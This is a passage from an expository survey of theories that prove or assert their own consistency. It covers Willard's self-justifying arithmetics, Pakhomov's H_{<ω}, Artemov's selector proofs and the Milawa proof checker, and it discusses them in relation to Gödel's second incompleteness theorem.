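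The theories fail to meet one of the other conditions that Gödel's argument requires. The first derivability condition, D1, holds in IS(PA) because any particular proof can be checked in it by calculation. If D2 and D3 also held, IS(PA) would be inconsistent, so at least one of them must fail.

The condition that probably fails is D2, modus ponens for provability. Combining tableau proofs of φ → ψ and φ into a proof of ψ means removing the lemma φ, and IS(PA) has no general way to prove that the much longer result exists. Joining two Hilbert-style proofs adds much less length, but ISREF(PA) may be unable to prove that even this result exists, because it doesn't prove that every number has a larger one.

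Gödel's argument requires fast growth to combine proofs, but not to construct a self-referring sentence. Willard may have encouraged the mistake of thinking that self-reference requires it too when he wrote, in his 2013 paper on self-justifying systems, that fast growth will "invoke the force of Gödel's seminal diagonalization machinery".

### How far the method stretches

In 2005 Willard restored a limited use of lemmas to tableau proofs. As Willard explains in the 2013 paper, that version of IS(A) covers chains of tableau proofs in which each proof may use earlier results as axioms, provided those results are no more complex than Π1 sentences or their negations. This amounts to a limited modus ponens. The consistency axiom is also stronger, ruling out proofs of both a Π1 sentence and its negation. A weak theory may not be able to derive this from the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof.

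Willard's arithmetics cannot consistently assert their own consistency if proofs may use lemmas of the next level of complexity, "for every v there is a w such that ...". One such lemma is that v · 2^(2^n) exists for every v. Applying it twice gives the same lemma for n + 1, because 2^(2^n) times itself is 2^(2^(n+1)). A proof can therefore reach 2^(2^n) in about n lemmas, as fast as repeated squaring.

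Another version, from 2018, lets a tableau proof assume "Ψ or not Ψ" for any Ψ whose quantifiers are all bounded. The proof can then split into two branches, proving Ψ in the branch that assumes "not Ψ" and using Ψ as a lemma in the other. Willard notes that the method fails for sentences with two levels of unbounded quantifiers, and leaves open whether it works for sentences with one level.

The 2013 paper also replaces the infinitely many Group 2 axioms of IS(A), one for each Π1 sentence, with a single axiom. Willard uses a bounded formula Test(t, x), which is true, roughly, when x does not reveal a counterexample to the Π1 sentence with code t. The new axiom is that if A proves the sentence with code t, then Test(t, x) holds for every x.

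However, when A proves that multiplication is commutative, the finite theory proves only that Test(t, x) holds for every x, where t is the code of the commutative law. PA can prove that this is equivalent to the law itself, but the finite theory may not be able to. Willard suggests that engineers could choose several tests and add whatever Π1 axioms an application needs. That might work for a particular application, but the engineers would have to decide in advance which theorems will matter.

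The Hilbert-style theories can't be strengthened as much. One modest improvement is to make the bitwise "or" of two numbers total. This operation combines 5 (101 in binary) and 2 (010) into 7 (111). The result can be larger than both inputs, but it never has more binary digits than the longer one. If binary strings represent finite sets, the operation is set union.

A later Hilbert-style theory still needed infinitely many constants, one for each power of 2. Willard (2016), in *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol*, replaces them with a function θ that, starting from just 0, 1 and 2, generates a name for every number. The axioms leave the values of θ partly undetermined. The consistency proof depends on a conjecture that Willard considered almost certainly true but that was still unproved in 2018.

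### The tangibility reflection principle

None of these theories can prove reflection, □Ψ → Ψ, for every Π1 sentence Ψ. Willard's substitute is the *tangibility reflection principle*. It uses the idea of a tangible number, meaning one that is well below some other number. In the 2013 version, x is tangible if there is a number v such that x < √v. The principle says:

> If Ψ has a proof and x is tangible, then Ψ holds when its unbounded "for all" quantifiers range only over the numbers up to x.

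The theory proves this for every sentence Ψ. Suppose we add only an axiom stating that a proof of Goldbach's conjecture exists. The tangibility principle then lets the theory prove that no tangible number is a counterexample, whereas full reflection would let it prove the conjecture itself.

From outside the theory, we can see that this amounts to the same thing, because every number x is tangible if we take v to be (x + 1)². But the theory can't prove that this square always exists. If it could, it would have reflection for all Π1 sentences and would be inconsistent. Willard shows that a theory with such a principle does become inconsistent if we add an axiom that every product exists.

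The principle gives full reflection for sentences with no unbounded "for all" quantifiers to restrict, such as "there is a number with property P" and the equation 0 = 1. Reflection for 0 = 1 gives the theory's consistency.

The gap is much narrower in ISREF(A), where x is tangible as long as at least two numbers are larger than it. ISREF(A) also proves, for every Ψ, that if p codes a proof of Ψ, then Ψ holds when its "for all" quantifiers range over the numbers *below* p. Willard remarks that essentially no consistent theory can prove this for the numbers *up to and including* p.

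### The claim is put in by hand

One objection is that IS(PA) proves its own consistency only because Willard added that consistency as an axiom. The proof is one line that states the axiom, and an inconsistent theory could prove its own consistency in the same way.

Willard accepts that the theory assumes its own consistency rather than proving it, but he doesn't consider this a flaw. His aim was to find a theory that can include this assumption without becoming inconsistent, which most theories can't. He adds that an axiom is more useful than a theorem when a theory lacks modus ponens, because tableau proofs can use axioms but not earlier theorems.

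This is a good defence of the mathematics. The hard part is the proof from outside that the axiom is true, and nothing about that is put in by hand. But the reply also concedes that the theory's own proof gives us no reason to believe that the theory is consistent. Our reason is the outside proof, which relies on the consistency of PA. (Pakhomov's theory, in the next section, has no such axiom, so this complaint doesn't apply to it.)

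### Numbers out of reach

The other common complaint, discussed in the previous section, is that the theories can't give short proofs that numbers like 2^(2^100) exist. Willard replies that engineers don't need such numbers. The 2013 paper says that after 100 squarings, the result has more binary digits than the universe has atoms. That is an overstatement, since 2^100 is about 10^30 and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. It would take about 266 squarings, though a number with 10^30 digits is already too long to write down.

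Engineers can also avoid unlimited multiplication in many practical calculations. For any fixed k, the theories can prove that all numbers of up to k bits have products. Willard shows that the theories can also treat floating-point multiplication, which rounds the result, as total. He shows the same for an operation that gives the product of two numbers as two separate halves, much as a processor stores the product of two 64-bit numbers in two 64-bit registers.

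Losing general statements limits these theories more than losing enormous numbers does. Joining two files roughly multiplies their codes, so IS(PA) doesn't prove that any two files can be joined. It can prove this for files up to any fixed size, so a programmer using it to verify a file-joining routine would have to choose a maximum file size first.

### Is there a practical use?

Willard argues that future engineering will need self-justifying logics. The most concrete benefit in the 2013 paper is saving time. Once a program working in the 2005 version has proved a Π1 sentence, the consistency axiom implies that the sentence's negation has no proof, so the program needn't search for one. But a programmer can write that rule into the software without the axiom, because the rule is safe if the logic is consistent, and the axiom gives no protection if it isn't.

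Willard also conjectures that people can motivate themselves to think only because they have an instinctive faith in their own consistency, and that computers will need something similar. The papers offer no evidence for this. Mathematicians rely on PA even though it doesn't prove its own consistency, and a program that searches for proofs runs just as well without an axiom asserting its system's consistency.

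Willard goes much further in the 2018 paper. He imagines that global warming makes the Earth uninhabitable for mammals, and that computers and robots restore it over thousands of years and repopulate it from frozen embryos. The computers would rely on self-justifying logics to organise their reasoning. But this scenario doesn't require a logic that asserts its own consistency. The machines would need reliable software, which engineers can verify in ordinary logics that allow lemmas and multiplication.

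Willard's claims about the mathematics are more modest and more convincing. In the same paper, he estimates that Gödel's theorem rules out about 97 per cent of what Hilbert wanted, and he presents the self-justifying theories as part of the remaining 3 per cent.

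## Can a theory prove its own consistency without an axiom that says so?

Willard's theories prove their own consistency from an axiom that asserts it. In 2019 the logician Fedor Pakhomov published a theory, H_{<ω}, that proves its own Hilbert-style consistency without such an axiom. Its axioms are about sets, not proofs, codes or consistency.

### The axioms

Pakhomov starts from a smaller theory, H. Its language has the membership symbol ∈ and one function, which we will write as level(x). H has three kinds of axiom:

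- **Extensionality.** Two sets are equal exactly when they have the same members: x = y ↔ ∀z(z ∈ x ↔ z ∈ y).
- **Separation.** Any property φ picks out a subset of any set x: ∃y∀z(z ∈ y ↔ z ∈ x ∧ φ(z)). There is one axiom for each formula φ.
- **Levels.** A set y is in level(x) exactly when some member z of x has a level that includes all of y: y ∈ level(x) ↔ ∃z ∈ x (y ⊆ level(z)).

The levels axiom determines level(x) from the levels of x's members alone, so it isn't circular, although it looks that way. Set theorists build sets in stages. V_0 is the empty set, and each later stage V_{n+1} is the set of all subsets of V_n. The axiom makes level(x) the lowest stage that contains every member of x. The empty set has no members, so its level is V_0. The only member of {∅} is ∅, which first appears in V_1 as the only subset of V_0, so the level of {∅} is V_1.

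In set theory each number is usually defined as the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is ∅, 1 is {0} and 2 is {0, 1}. H_{<ω} adds to H an axiom ∃x Nmb_n(x) for each number n, which means that n exists. Nmb_0(x) means that x has no members. Nmb_{n+1}(x) means that, for some y with Nmb_n(y), the members of x are y and the members of y.

| Stage | Number of sets in it | Numbers in it |
|---|---|---|
| V_1 | 1 | 0 |
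| V_2 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| V_3 | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| V_4 | 16 | 0 to 3 |
| V_5 | 65,536 | 0 to 4 |
| V_6 | 2^65,536 | 0 to 5 |

### There may be a largest number

Suppose that the 16 sets in V_4 are the only sets there are. They are the subsets of V_3, whose members are 0, 1, 2 and {1}. All the axioms of H hold:

- Extensionality holds because the members of a set in V_4 are also in V_4, so two different sets still differ in some member.
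- Separation holds because V_4 contains every subset of each of its sets.
- The levels axiom holds because the level of any set in V_4 is V_0, V_1, V_2 or V_3, and V_4 contains all four.

The axioms for the numbers 0 to 3 hold too, but the axiom for 4 fails. The number 4 is the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, which is not in V_4 because every set in V_4 has only members from V_3, and 3 is not in V_3. To include 4 we need V_5, which has 65,536 sets but does not include 5.

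In general, V_{n+1} satisfies the axioms for 0 to n and makes n the largest number. This is why H_{<ω} can prove that each particular number exists but not that every number has a successor. Any proof is finite, so it uses the number axioms only up to some n. Those axioms are true in V_{n+1}, so the conclusion is true there too. But "every number has a successor" is false in V_{n+1}, so H_{<ω} can't prove it.

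Like Willard's functions, the level function never grows. Its value never appears at a later stage than its input, so it still works wherever we cut off the hierarchy.

*Recursive functions and existentially closed structures* (2017) calls a theory "locally finitely satisfiable" if every finite set of its axioms has a finite model. No such theory interprets Q. Since Q has only seven axioms, an interpretation would use finitely many of the theory's axioms, and a finite model of those would yield a finite model of Q. But Q has no finite model, because its successor function never repeats a value and never takes the value 0. H_{<ω} is locally finitely satisfiable, so Pudlák's theorem, which covers theories that interpret Q, doesn't apply to it.

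What H_{<ω} has and Q lacks is induction. Although no axiom mentions it, H proves induction for every property that its language can express. The proof resembles Russell's paradox and is easiest to follow in a version of H that can also talk about collections of sets:

1. Call a property *inherited* if a set has it whenever all the set's members do. Induction is then the claim that every set has every inherited property.
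2. Let WF be the collection of sets that do have every inherited property, and suppose that some set x is not in WF.
3. Pakhomov shows that level(x) then contains everything in WF. By separation, there is a set w whose members are exactly the sets in WF.
4. All of w's members have every inherited property, so w has them too. Hence w is in WF, and w is a member of itself.
5. But "is not a member of itself" is an inherited property, so w is not a member of itself, which is a contradiction.

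### A finite model for every proof

The consistency of H_{<ω} follows from the same finite models. Suppose p is a proof of a contradiction, and let n be the largest number whose axiom appears in p. All the axioms in p are true in V_{n+1}, so every line of p is true there, including the contradiction. That is impossible, so there is no such p.

To turn this argument into a theorem of H_{<ω}, Pakhomov first carries it out in elementary arithmetic (EA), where 2^x always has a value, and then transfers the result to H.

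EA is about numbers, so we have to code sets as numbers. In a scheme due to Wilhelm Ackermann, the binary digits of a number list the members of a set. For example, 11 is 2^3 + 2^1 + 2^0, so it codes the set whose members have the codes 3, 1 and 0. The code 0 stands for the empty set, 1 for {0}, and 3, which is 2^1 + 2^0, for {0, 1}. So 11 codes {0, 1, 2}, which is the number 3. The sets in V_4 have the codes 0 to 15. The number 4 has the code 2^11 + 11, or 2,059, which is among the codes for V_5.

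The stages grow like a tower of exponents. Let T(0) = 0 and T(n + 1) = 2^T(n), which gives 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. V_n has T(n) sets, so EA can build V_n only if T(n) exists. EA proves that T(n) exists for each particular n, but not that it exists for all n, which would require the superexponential axiom of EA⁺.

EA therefore cannot carry out the argument for every p, but it can for every p such that T(p) exists. These numbers form what Pakhomov calls the superexponential cut. It is a cut because T(0) exists, and if T(x) exists, then so does T(x + 1), which is 2^T(x).

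For any p in the cut, T(p) is far larger than necessary. The axiom for n describes n in terms of n − 1, and so on down to 0, so its length grows with n, and the code of a proof that contains it grows exponentially in n. Pakhomov gave the bound n ≤ log₂ p in a 2019 talk, *On limits of applicability of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*. So if T(p) exists, T(n + 1) does too, and EA can build V_{n+1}. EA can then show line by line that everything in p is true in this model. Its limited induction is enough for this, because checking a sentence in a finite model is a bounded computation. So EA proves that no number in the superexponential cut codes a proof of a contradiction in H_{<ω}.

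### Getting the result back into the theory

The talk also gave an intuition for why H can follow this argument. If a proof p exists, then p is a number and hence a set, so level(p) exists as well, and it is V_p. The model V_{n+1} lies far down inside V_p. The stages in between leave plenty of room to define which lines of p are true in the model. (For small p there may not be enough room, but H can check those cases one by one.)

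Pakhomov's published proof goes through a conservation lemma. Its simplest version is about H^ω, which extends H with collections of sets, collections of those collections, and so on:

**H^ω proves a Π1 sentence φ if and only if EA proves that φ holds for all numbers in the superexponential cut.**

Here φ has to express addition and multiplication as relations, as in Willard's theories, because sums and products need not exist.

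The superexponential cut arises because there are two ways to count with sets. One can use the particular sets 0, 1, 2 and so on, as H does, or the sizes of sets, which behave like the numbers of EA. For example, V_4 has 16 members, but the only numbers among them are 0 to 3. Whenever the number n exists, so does V_n, which has T(n) members. So if the first method reaches n, the second reaches T(n), which is the condition for n to be in the cut.

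We need only one direction of the lemma, from EA to H^ω. Suppose H^ω doesn't prove φ. Then H^ω has a model in which φ fails for some numbers. Pakhomov trims this model and then converts its collections into new sets above the old ones, the collections of collections into further sets above those, and so on. In the resulting model, every set has a set of all its subsets. A set with x members has 2^x subsets, so sizes in this model obey the axioms of EA. The numbers for which φ failed are in the cut, so EA doesn't prove that φ holds throughout the cut.

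H has no collections to convert, so its version of the lemma is weaker. If EA proves φ for the cut, then for some n, H proves φ for all numbers that have at least n numbers above them. If there is a largest number, this leaves out the top n. Pakhomov covers these by rewriting φ so that it refers to each number as a sum of two smaller ones. For example, if n is 10 and the largest number is 20, then 20 has no numbers above it, but it is 10 + 10, and 10 has ten numbers above it. (If there are too few numbers for this, H can check φ directly.) EA then has to prove φ for numbers up to twice as large as those in the cut. It can do this for the consistency statement, because V_{n+1} needs so much less than T(p).

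This proof doesn't use the number axioms, so H alone proves that H_{<ω} is consistent, even though H_{<ω} is strictly stronger than H, which doesn't prove that the number 1 exists. Pudlák's theorem rules out such a proof for the theories it covers.

Proving the theory's consistency from outside requires a much weaker assumption than Willard's argument, which relied on the consistency of PA. For H_{<ω}, it's enough to assume that towers of exponents exist, because then every p is in the cut. EA⁺ therefore proves that H_{<ω} is consistent.

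### More natural, but weaker

Pakhomov claims only that H_{<ω} is "sufficiently natural", in comparison with Willard's theories, which contain an axiom built to refer to itself. Extensionality and separation are standard axioms of set theory. H also describes something mathematicians already cared about, the stages of the set hierarchy. If separation covers all collections, not just those that a formula can define, then the models of H are exactly these stages, including the infinite ones. The result needs only mild conditions on how proofs are coded, for example that the code of a proof is at least twice the length of any formula in it.

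The level function is the least familiar part. Ordinary set theory defines it from membership, so it doesn't need to assume it. H relies heavily on the function because it guarantees that wherever there is a number n, there are also T(n) sets.

H_{<ω} proves much less about arithmetic than IS(PA), which proves all the Π1 theorems of PA. H_{<ω} proves the Π1 theorems of EA, but it doesn't prove that EA is consistent. If it did, EA would prove its own consistency for the numbers in the superexponential cut, and no consistent extension of Q can do that for any of its cuts.

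Much of ordinary mathematics is also unprovable in H_{<ω}. Euclid's theorem that there is a prime above every number implies that there is no largest number, so H_{<ω} can't prove it. It can prove only particular cases, such as that there is a prime above 1,000. It also can't prove that infinite sets exist, which rules out the usual construction of the real numbers.

Even basic constructions can fail near the top of the hierarchy. In V_4 the set 3 exists but {3} does not. Set theorists usually code the ordered pair (0, 1) as {{0}, {0, 1}}, which is in V_4, but the set of all four ordered pairs of members of {0, 1} first appears in V_5. So Pakhomov can't assume that the set of all ordered pairs from two given sets exists, although set theorists normally define functions as subsets of such sets. Pakhomov defines addition in H by constructing it for all but the last five numbers and then handling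 those five separately.

H^ω avoids some of these problems, because pairs that don't form a set can still form a collection. With the number axioms added, it also proves its own consistency, by nearly the same argument. In the finite model, sets come from V_{n+1}, collections of sets from V_{n+2}, and so on. Pakhomov considers this theory even more interesting than H_{<ω}, but neither proves that every number has a successor.

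### Interpretations and other limits

When Albert Visser read a draft of Pakhomov's paper, he noticed that H_{<ω} and the weak arithmetic R interpret each other. To interpret R in H_{<ω}, one gives every missing sum or product the value 0. R's axioms still hold, because those about sums and products concern only particular numbers. The other direction follows from Visser's earlier result that R interprets every locally finitely satisfiable theory whose axioms a computer can list.

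As Pakhomov expected, R nevertheless doesn't prove its own consistency. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) takes this as a sign of how much the two incompleteness theorems differ. If the first theorem applies to a theory T and to every theory that interprets T, then any theory that interprets T also has this property. The second theorem doesn't carry over in this way, since it holds for R and fails for H_{<ω}. Whether a theory can prove its own consistency therefore depends on more than which other theories it can interpret.

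The survey also describes a self-verifying theory, due to Karl-Georg Niebergall, that gives up something quite different. It contains all of PA, and its theorems are the sentences that both of these theories prove:

- A, which is PA plus the uniform reflection principle for PA;
- B, which is PA plus every true Π1 sentence.

A proves that B is consistent. If PA plus some true Π1 sentence π led to a contradiction, PA would prove ¬π, and by reflection π would be false. B proves that A is consistent, because "A is consistent" is a true Π1 sentence and so one of B's axioms. A contradiction in Niebergall's theory would be a contradiction in both A and B, so each proves that the theory is consistent, and therefore so does the theory itself. Pudlák's theorem doesn't apply, because no computer can list the theory's axioms. This also means that no program can check proofs in the theory.

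In *Finitely Axiomatized Theories Lack Self-Comprehension* (2021), Pakhomov and Visser proved a limit that applies even to theories with no arithmetic. Any theory T with finitely many axioms can be extended with collections of its objects, one for each property definable without quantifying over collections. If T is consistent, it cannot interpret this extension using single objects of T to represent the extension's objects and collections.

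When T can code finite sequences of its objects, the proof is short. The extended theory interprets S¹₂ plus Con(T). If T interpreted the extended theory, it would also interpret S¹₂ plus Con(T), which no consistent theory can do, by a version of Gödel's second theorem. The new part of the result covers theories that cannot code sequences. It doesn't apply to H_{<ω}, which has no finite axiomatization, because any finite set of its theorems has a finite model and H_{<ω} has none.

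## Can a strong theory verify a weaker claim about itself?

Willard and Pakhomov weaken a theory until it can prove its own consistency. The alternative is to keep a strong theory such as PA and accept a proof of a weaker claim. PA proves several claims close to Con(PA), and the logician Sergei Artemov argues that one of them expresses what consistency has always meant.

### Every finite part of PA

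For any finite set F of PA's infinitely many axioms, PA proves Con(F).

The natural argument for consistency is that the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA can't define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity n, measured by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. Call this definition Trₙ. The proof of Con(F) then runs as follows:

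1. Suppose that F yields a proof of 0 = 1. The proof may use lemmas of any complexity, so we first remove them. PA can justify this step because, unlike EA, it proves that towers of exponents always exist.
2. The lemma-free proof contains only formulas built from parts of F's axioms, so a single Trₙ covers them all.
3. PA proves that F's axioms are true in the sense of Trₙ, and that each step of the proof preserves this kind of truth.
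4. But 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so the proof can't exist.

Grobner sketches this argument without the first step and chooses n after looking at the proof. That can rule out any one proof, but not all of them in a single sentence. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck (2019) points out in *Provability of Consistency* that PA has no truth definition in which n is a variable.

For the same reason, the proofs of Con(F) for different finite sets F of PA's axioms don't combine into one proof that every such F is consistent. Any proof of 0 = 1 in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so "every finite part of PA is consistent" is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA doesn't prove. PA does prove that, for each F, it has a proof of Con(F).

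Someone who trusts PA can therefore learn that the axioms used in a particular piece of work are consistent. The proof of Con(F) gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts those axioms, because it uses induction for formulas more complex than those in F. If F is strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply, it can't prove Con(F) itself.

### No short contradictions

We can also limit the length of proofs rather than the axioms. Let Con(PA, n) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has n symbols or fewer. PA can prove this for each n by checking every string of up to n symbols. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^100 strings of length 100, so this kind of proof soon becomes too long to write out.

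Pudlák found much shorter proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports that the length of these proofs is at most a polynomial in n for a wide class of theories. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so one can write out a truth definition for those formulas in PA and argue as before.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives a lower bound of n^ε on the length of the shortest proof, for some ε greater than 0. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that the proof of this bound adapts Gödel's original argument to proofs of limited length. The statement Con(PA, 10^1000) is short, but if ε were 1/10, its shortest proof in PA would have at least 10^100 symbols.

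If PA were inconsistent, it would prove Con(PA, n) for every n anyway, so a sceptic would want a proof in a weaker theory. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* describes such a sceptic, Ulphia, who finds these statements meaningful only when n is small enough to be feasible. Pudlák and others conjecture that in sufficiently weak theories the length of the proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. If that's right, any proof Ulphia could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she might reasonably go on searching for longer ones.

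According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a fast program can write out PA's proof of Con(PA, n) for any given n, and the weak theory S¹₂ proves that the program always works. So S¹₂ proves "for every n, PA proves Con(PA, n)". It doesn't follow that S¹₂ or PA proves "for every n, Con(PA, n)", which is equivalent to Con(PA).

### Changing the description of the axioms

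In 1960 Solomon Feferman kept the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) the same but changed the formula that describes them. Pakhomov cites this as an early case of PA proving a consistency statement for itself.

One way is to list PA's axioms in order and count the nth as an axiom only if the first n are consistent together. If PA is consistent, this description picks out exactly the usual axioms. PA can prove that the axioms described this way are consistent by considering two cases. If every initial part of the list is consistent, so is the whole list, because a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. If some initial part is inconsistent, the description includes only the axioms before the first one that makes the list inconsistent, and those are consistent together.

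A user can't learn from this whether PA is consistent because, as with Rosser's definition of provability, the description would exclude the evidence if PA were inconsistent. The description is also useless for checking proofs, since the user would have to know that the first n axioms are consistent before accepting the nth.

Feferman also showed that ordinary descriptions don't allow this. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016) state the result in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*. If a theory is consistent and contains enough of PA, and a search can confirm that something is an axiom under the chosen description, then the theory doesn't prove the resulting consistency statement.

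Niebergall's self-verifying theory consists of the theorems shared by A (PA plus uniform reflection for PA) and B (PA plus all true Π1 sentences). B's proof that this theory is consistent uses "A is consistent", which is an axiom of B only if it's true. Anyone who can recognise this as a proof in B must therefore already know that A is consistent. Since A proves everything that Niebergall's theory does, they also already know that Niebergall's theory is consistent.

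### Artemov's selector proofs

In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Artemov proposed that PA can prove its own consistency if we state consistency as Hilbert understood it. Hilbert wanted an operation that takes any derivation and shows that it doesn't lead to a contradiction, and a proof that the operation always succeeds.

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) therefore treats consistency as a scheme, an infinite series of sentences C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) means that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. A proof of the scheme needs a *selector* and a *verifier*. The selector is a program that takes any n and outputs a PA-proof of C(n). The verifier is a single PA-proof that the selector works for every n.

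Given a derivation D, Artemov's selector writes a PA-proof that does the following:

1. It proves the conjunction of all the sentences in D by copying the steps of D.
2. It uses a truth definition Trₙ, with n high enough to cover that conjunction, to conclude that every line of D is true.
3. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, and so is not a line of D.

A more complex derivation needs a higher n, which is not a problem because the selector produces a new proof for each derivation. Grobner extends the result to ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than PA.

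Artemov's best argument for accepting such proofs is that mathematicians already do. Complete induction is the principle that if a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. PA proves this separately for each property it can express, and textbooks state that PA proves complete induction because one recipe yields all the proofs. Artemov thinks the same standard should apply to consistency.

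The other argument is that Con(PA) is stronger than the statement that PA is consistent. In some non-standard models of PA, an infinitely large number "codes" a proof of 0 = 1, but no real derivation has such a code. Artemov concludes in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that Gödel's theorem is correct but does not imply that PA can't prove its own consistency.

### The missing generalization

The argument about non-standard models is weak. In *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Heck (2019) asked how one could understand Con(PA) except as standardly interpreted. On that interpretation, "every number" means every natural number, and Con(PA) means exactly that no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. The non-standard models show that PA doesn't prove Con(PA), but they don't show that Con(PA) means anything more. If they did, the usual formal version of Goldbach's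 conjecture would also mean more than mathematicians intend.

A more serious objection is that the verifier proves only "for every n, PA *proves* C(n)". To conclude "for every n, C(n)", we need to know that PA's theorems of this form are true. That is a reflection principle, which PA proves equivalent to Con(PA).

Artemov answers that the step is unnecessary, because a scheme consists of its instances and there is no further sentence to prove. For any particular n, PA can check the selector's proof of C(n) and derive C(n) from it. Selector proofs therefore add no new theorems to PA. This position is coherent, but it leaves open how much we learn from the verifier.

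Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that if a computation can check whether a number has some property, then a theory T has a selector proof of that property exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has the property". When the property is "does not code a proof of a contradiction in T", the statement T must prove becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent".

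A very simple selector is enough for this. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation as a proof of C(n). If so, it derives C(n) from 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that the selector always works. Heck pointed out on the mailing list that a theory weaker than PA proves the corresponding claim even for PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that this was a misunderstanding of the proposal.

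Artemov rejects the simple selector as a fake, much as logicians reject Rosser's definition. He requires a genuine selector to come from an informal mathematical argument that explains why a derivation can't contain 0 = 1. But if PA were inconsistent and we gave Artemov's own selector a derivation D of 0 = 1, it would copy D, apply the truth definition and output a formally correct PA-proof that D doesn't contain 0 = 1. The two selectors rest on different reasoning, but neither would expose the contradiction.

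Artemov says that the informal argument would fail if PA were inconsistent. That seems right, but then our assurance comes from the informal argument, not from the verifier. Anyone who finds that argument convincing already trusts PA's axioms. Artemov acknowledges in his 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory.

Given a derivation D, the selector produces a long proof that D doesn't end in 0 = 1, which the user could have found out by reading D's last line. PA can prove this about every derivation, but that would be true even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov argues that the result removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI systems. But Gödel's theorem never prevented a program from checking a particular derivation, and confidence in all future derivations still depends on trusting the theory.

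Selector proofs are more informative about other theories. By Gadsby's criterion, PA has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when PA proves that W is consistent if PA is. Someone who trusts PA can then safely use W. One such W is PA plus a "slow" consistency statement. This statement asserts the consistency of the finite part of PA with induction up to complexity n only if a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at n. PA doesn't prove this statement, so W is stronger than PA. But Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that the method can't prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

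Gadsby's paper also shows which selectors Gödel's theorem rules out. PA proves that the theorems of each of its finite parts are true. If PA could also verify that all of a selector's proofs used axioms from one finite part, it would prove the universal sentence. A selector for PA's consistency must therefore keep using new axioms as the derivations become more complex.

### Using a premise only once

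Ordinary logic lets a proof use the same premise any number of times. Logicians call this rule contraction, and the proof of Löb's theorem in the first section relies on it at line 6. That line combines lines 4 and 5, which both start from □L, so deriving □φ from □L uses □L twice.

Beklemishev and Shamkanov built a small logic without contraction in which the derivability conditions hold and self-referring sentences exist, but the usual argument fails. The system can't derive □(0 = 1) from □(□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1), an inference that expresses Gödel's theorem inside the system. They call the logic a toy example. It has no arithmetic, only sentence letters, a few logical connectives, □ and an operator for self-reference.

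The toy system doesn't prove its own consistency either, so it is not a counterexample to Gödel's theorem itself. Dropping contraction also doesn't guarantee that a theory of arithmetic escapes the theorem. Shamkanov studied a version of PA without the general contraction rule and found that proofs could still reuse premises of the form □φ. Gödel's argument needs no other contraction, so the theorem still holds there. In 2016 Beklemishev and Shamkanov knew of no convincing mathematical theory that avoids the theorem in this way. Studying such a logic shows where Gödel's argument reuses a premise, but gives no new reason to believe that any theory is consistent.

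## Can a proof checker be used to prove itself correct?

Gödel's second theorem, as Paulson states it, is about one sentence, the consistency statement Con(L) of a theory L. The claim that a proof checker C is faithful to L is a different sentence:

> For every x and φ, if C accepts x as a proof of φ, then some p is a proof of φ in L.

If L were inconsistent, every sentence would have a proof in L, so any checker would be faithful, even one that accepts a blank file. Faithfulness therefore doesn't imply consistency, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop L from proving that a checker is faithful. The theorem does apply to proving that a checker never accepts a contradiction, as Harrison (2006) points out in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, so anyone who wants to prove that has to work in another logic.

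Faithfulness is trivial to prove if C is the program that defines "proof in L", because x itself is then the p we need. The claim only becomes interesting when C accepts shortcuts that the definition doesn't allow.

### Milawa's eleven levels

A checker that accepts only the most basic steps can be short enough to inspect, but its proofs are far too long to write, and a practical prover is too complicated to inspect. In *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*, Davis (2007) proposed using a simple checker to verify a powerful prover. Asking the powerful prover to verify itself would be "like asking someone if they ever lie". By 2009, Davis had built the system, called Milawa.

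Milawa's logic is about natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs of these. Its functions are also programs in the programming language Lisp, so a checker written in Lisp is also a function in the logic, and theorems about it can be proved there. A proof is a tree of steps, each of which records its rule, its conclusion and the subproofs it relies on. The Level 1 checker, which is about 800 lines long, goes through the tree and tests each step against the rules.

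One of the rules is cut, which derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Another allows ¬A ∨ A at any time. There is no rule for swapping the two sides of an "or", so a Level 1 proof has to do this in three lines:

1. A ∨ B, which we already have.
2. ¬A ∨ A.
3. B ∨ A, from 1 and 2 by cut, with A in the place of C.

The Level 2 checker accepts the swap from A ∨ B to B ∨ A as a single step. To show that this is safe, Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and adds the lines Level 1 needs, then proved in Milawa's logic that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of B ∨ A. So whenever Level 2 accepts a swap, a Level 1 proof exists, and nobody has to write it out.

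Level 2 has 26 such shortcuts. The proof that it is faithful to Level 1 involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB, although about 80 per cent of the theorems and definitions are general groundwork. After checking this proof, Milawa's kernel switches to the Level 2 checker, which can check a proof that Level 3 is faithful, and so on. Each level adds steps that were too complex to verify at earlier levels. Level 11 is really a theorem prover, because it accepts a whole sequence of automated tactics as a single step.

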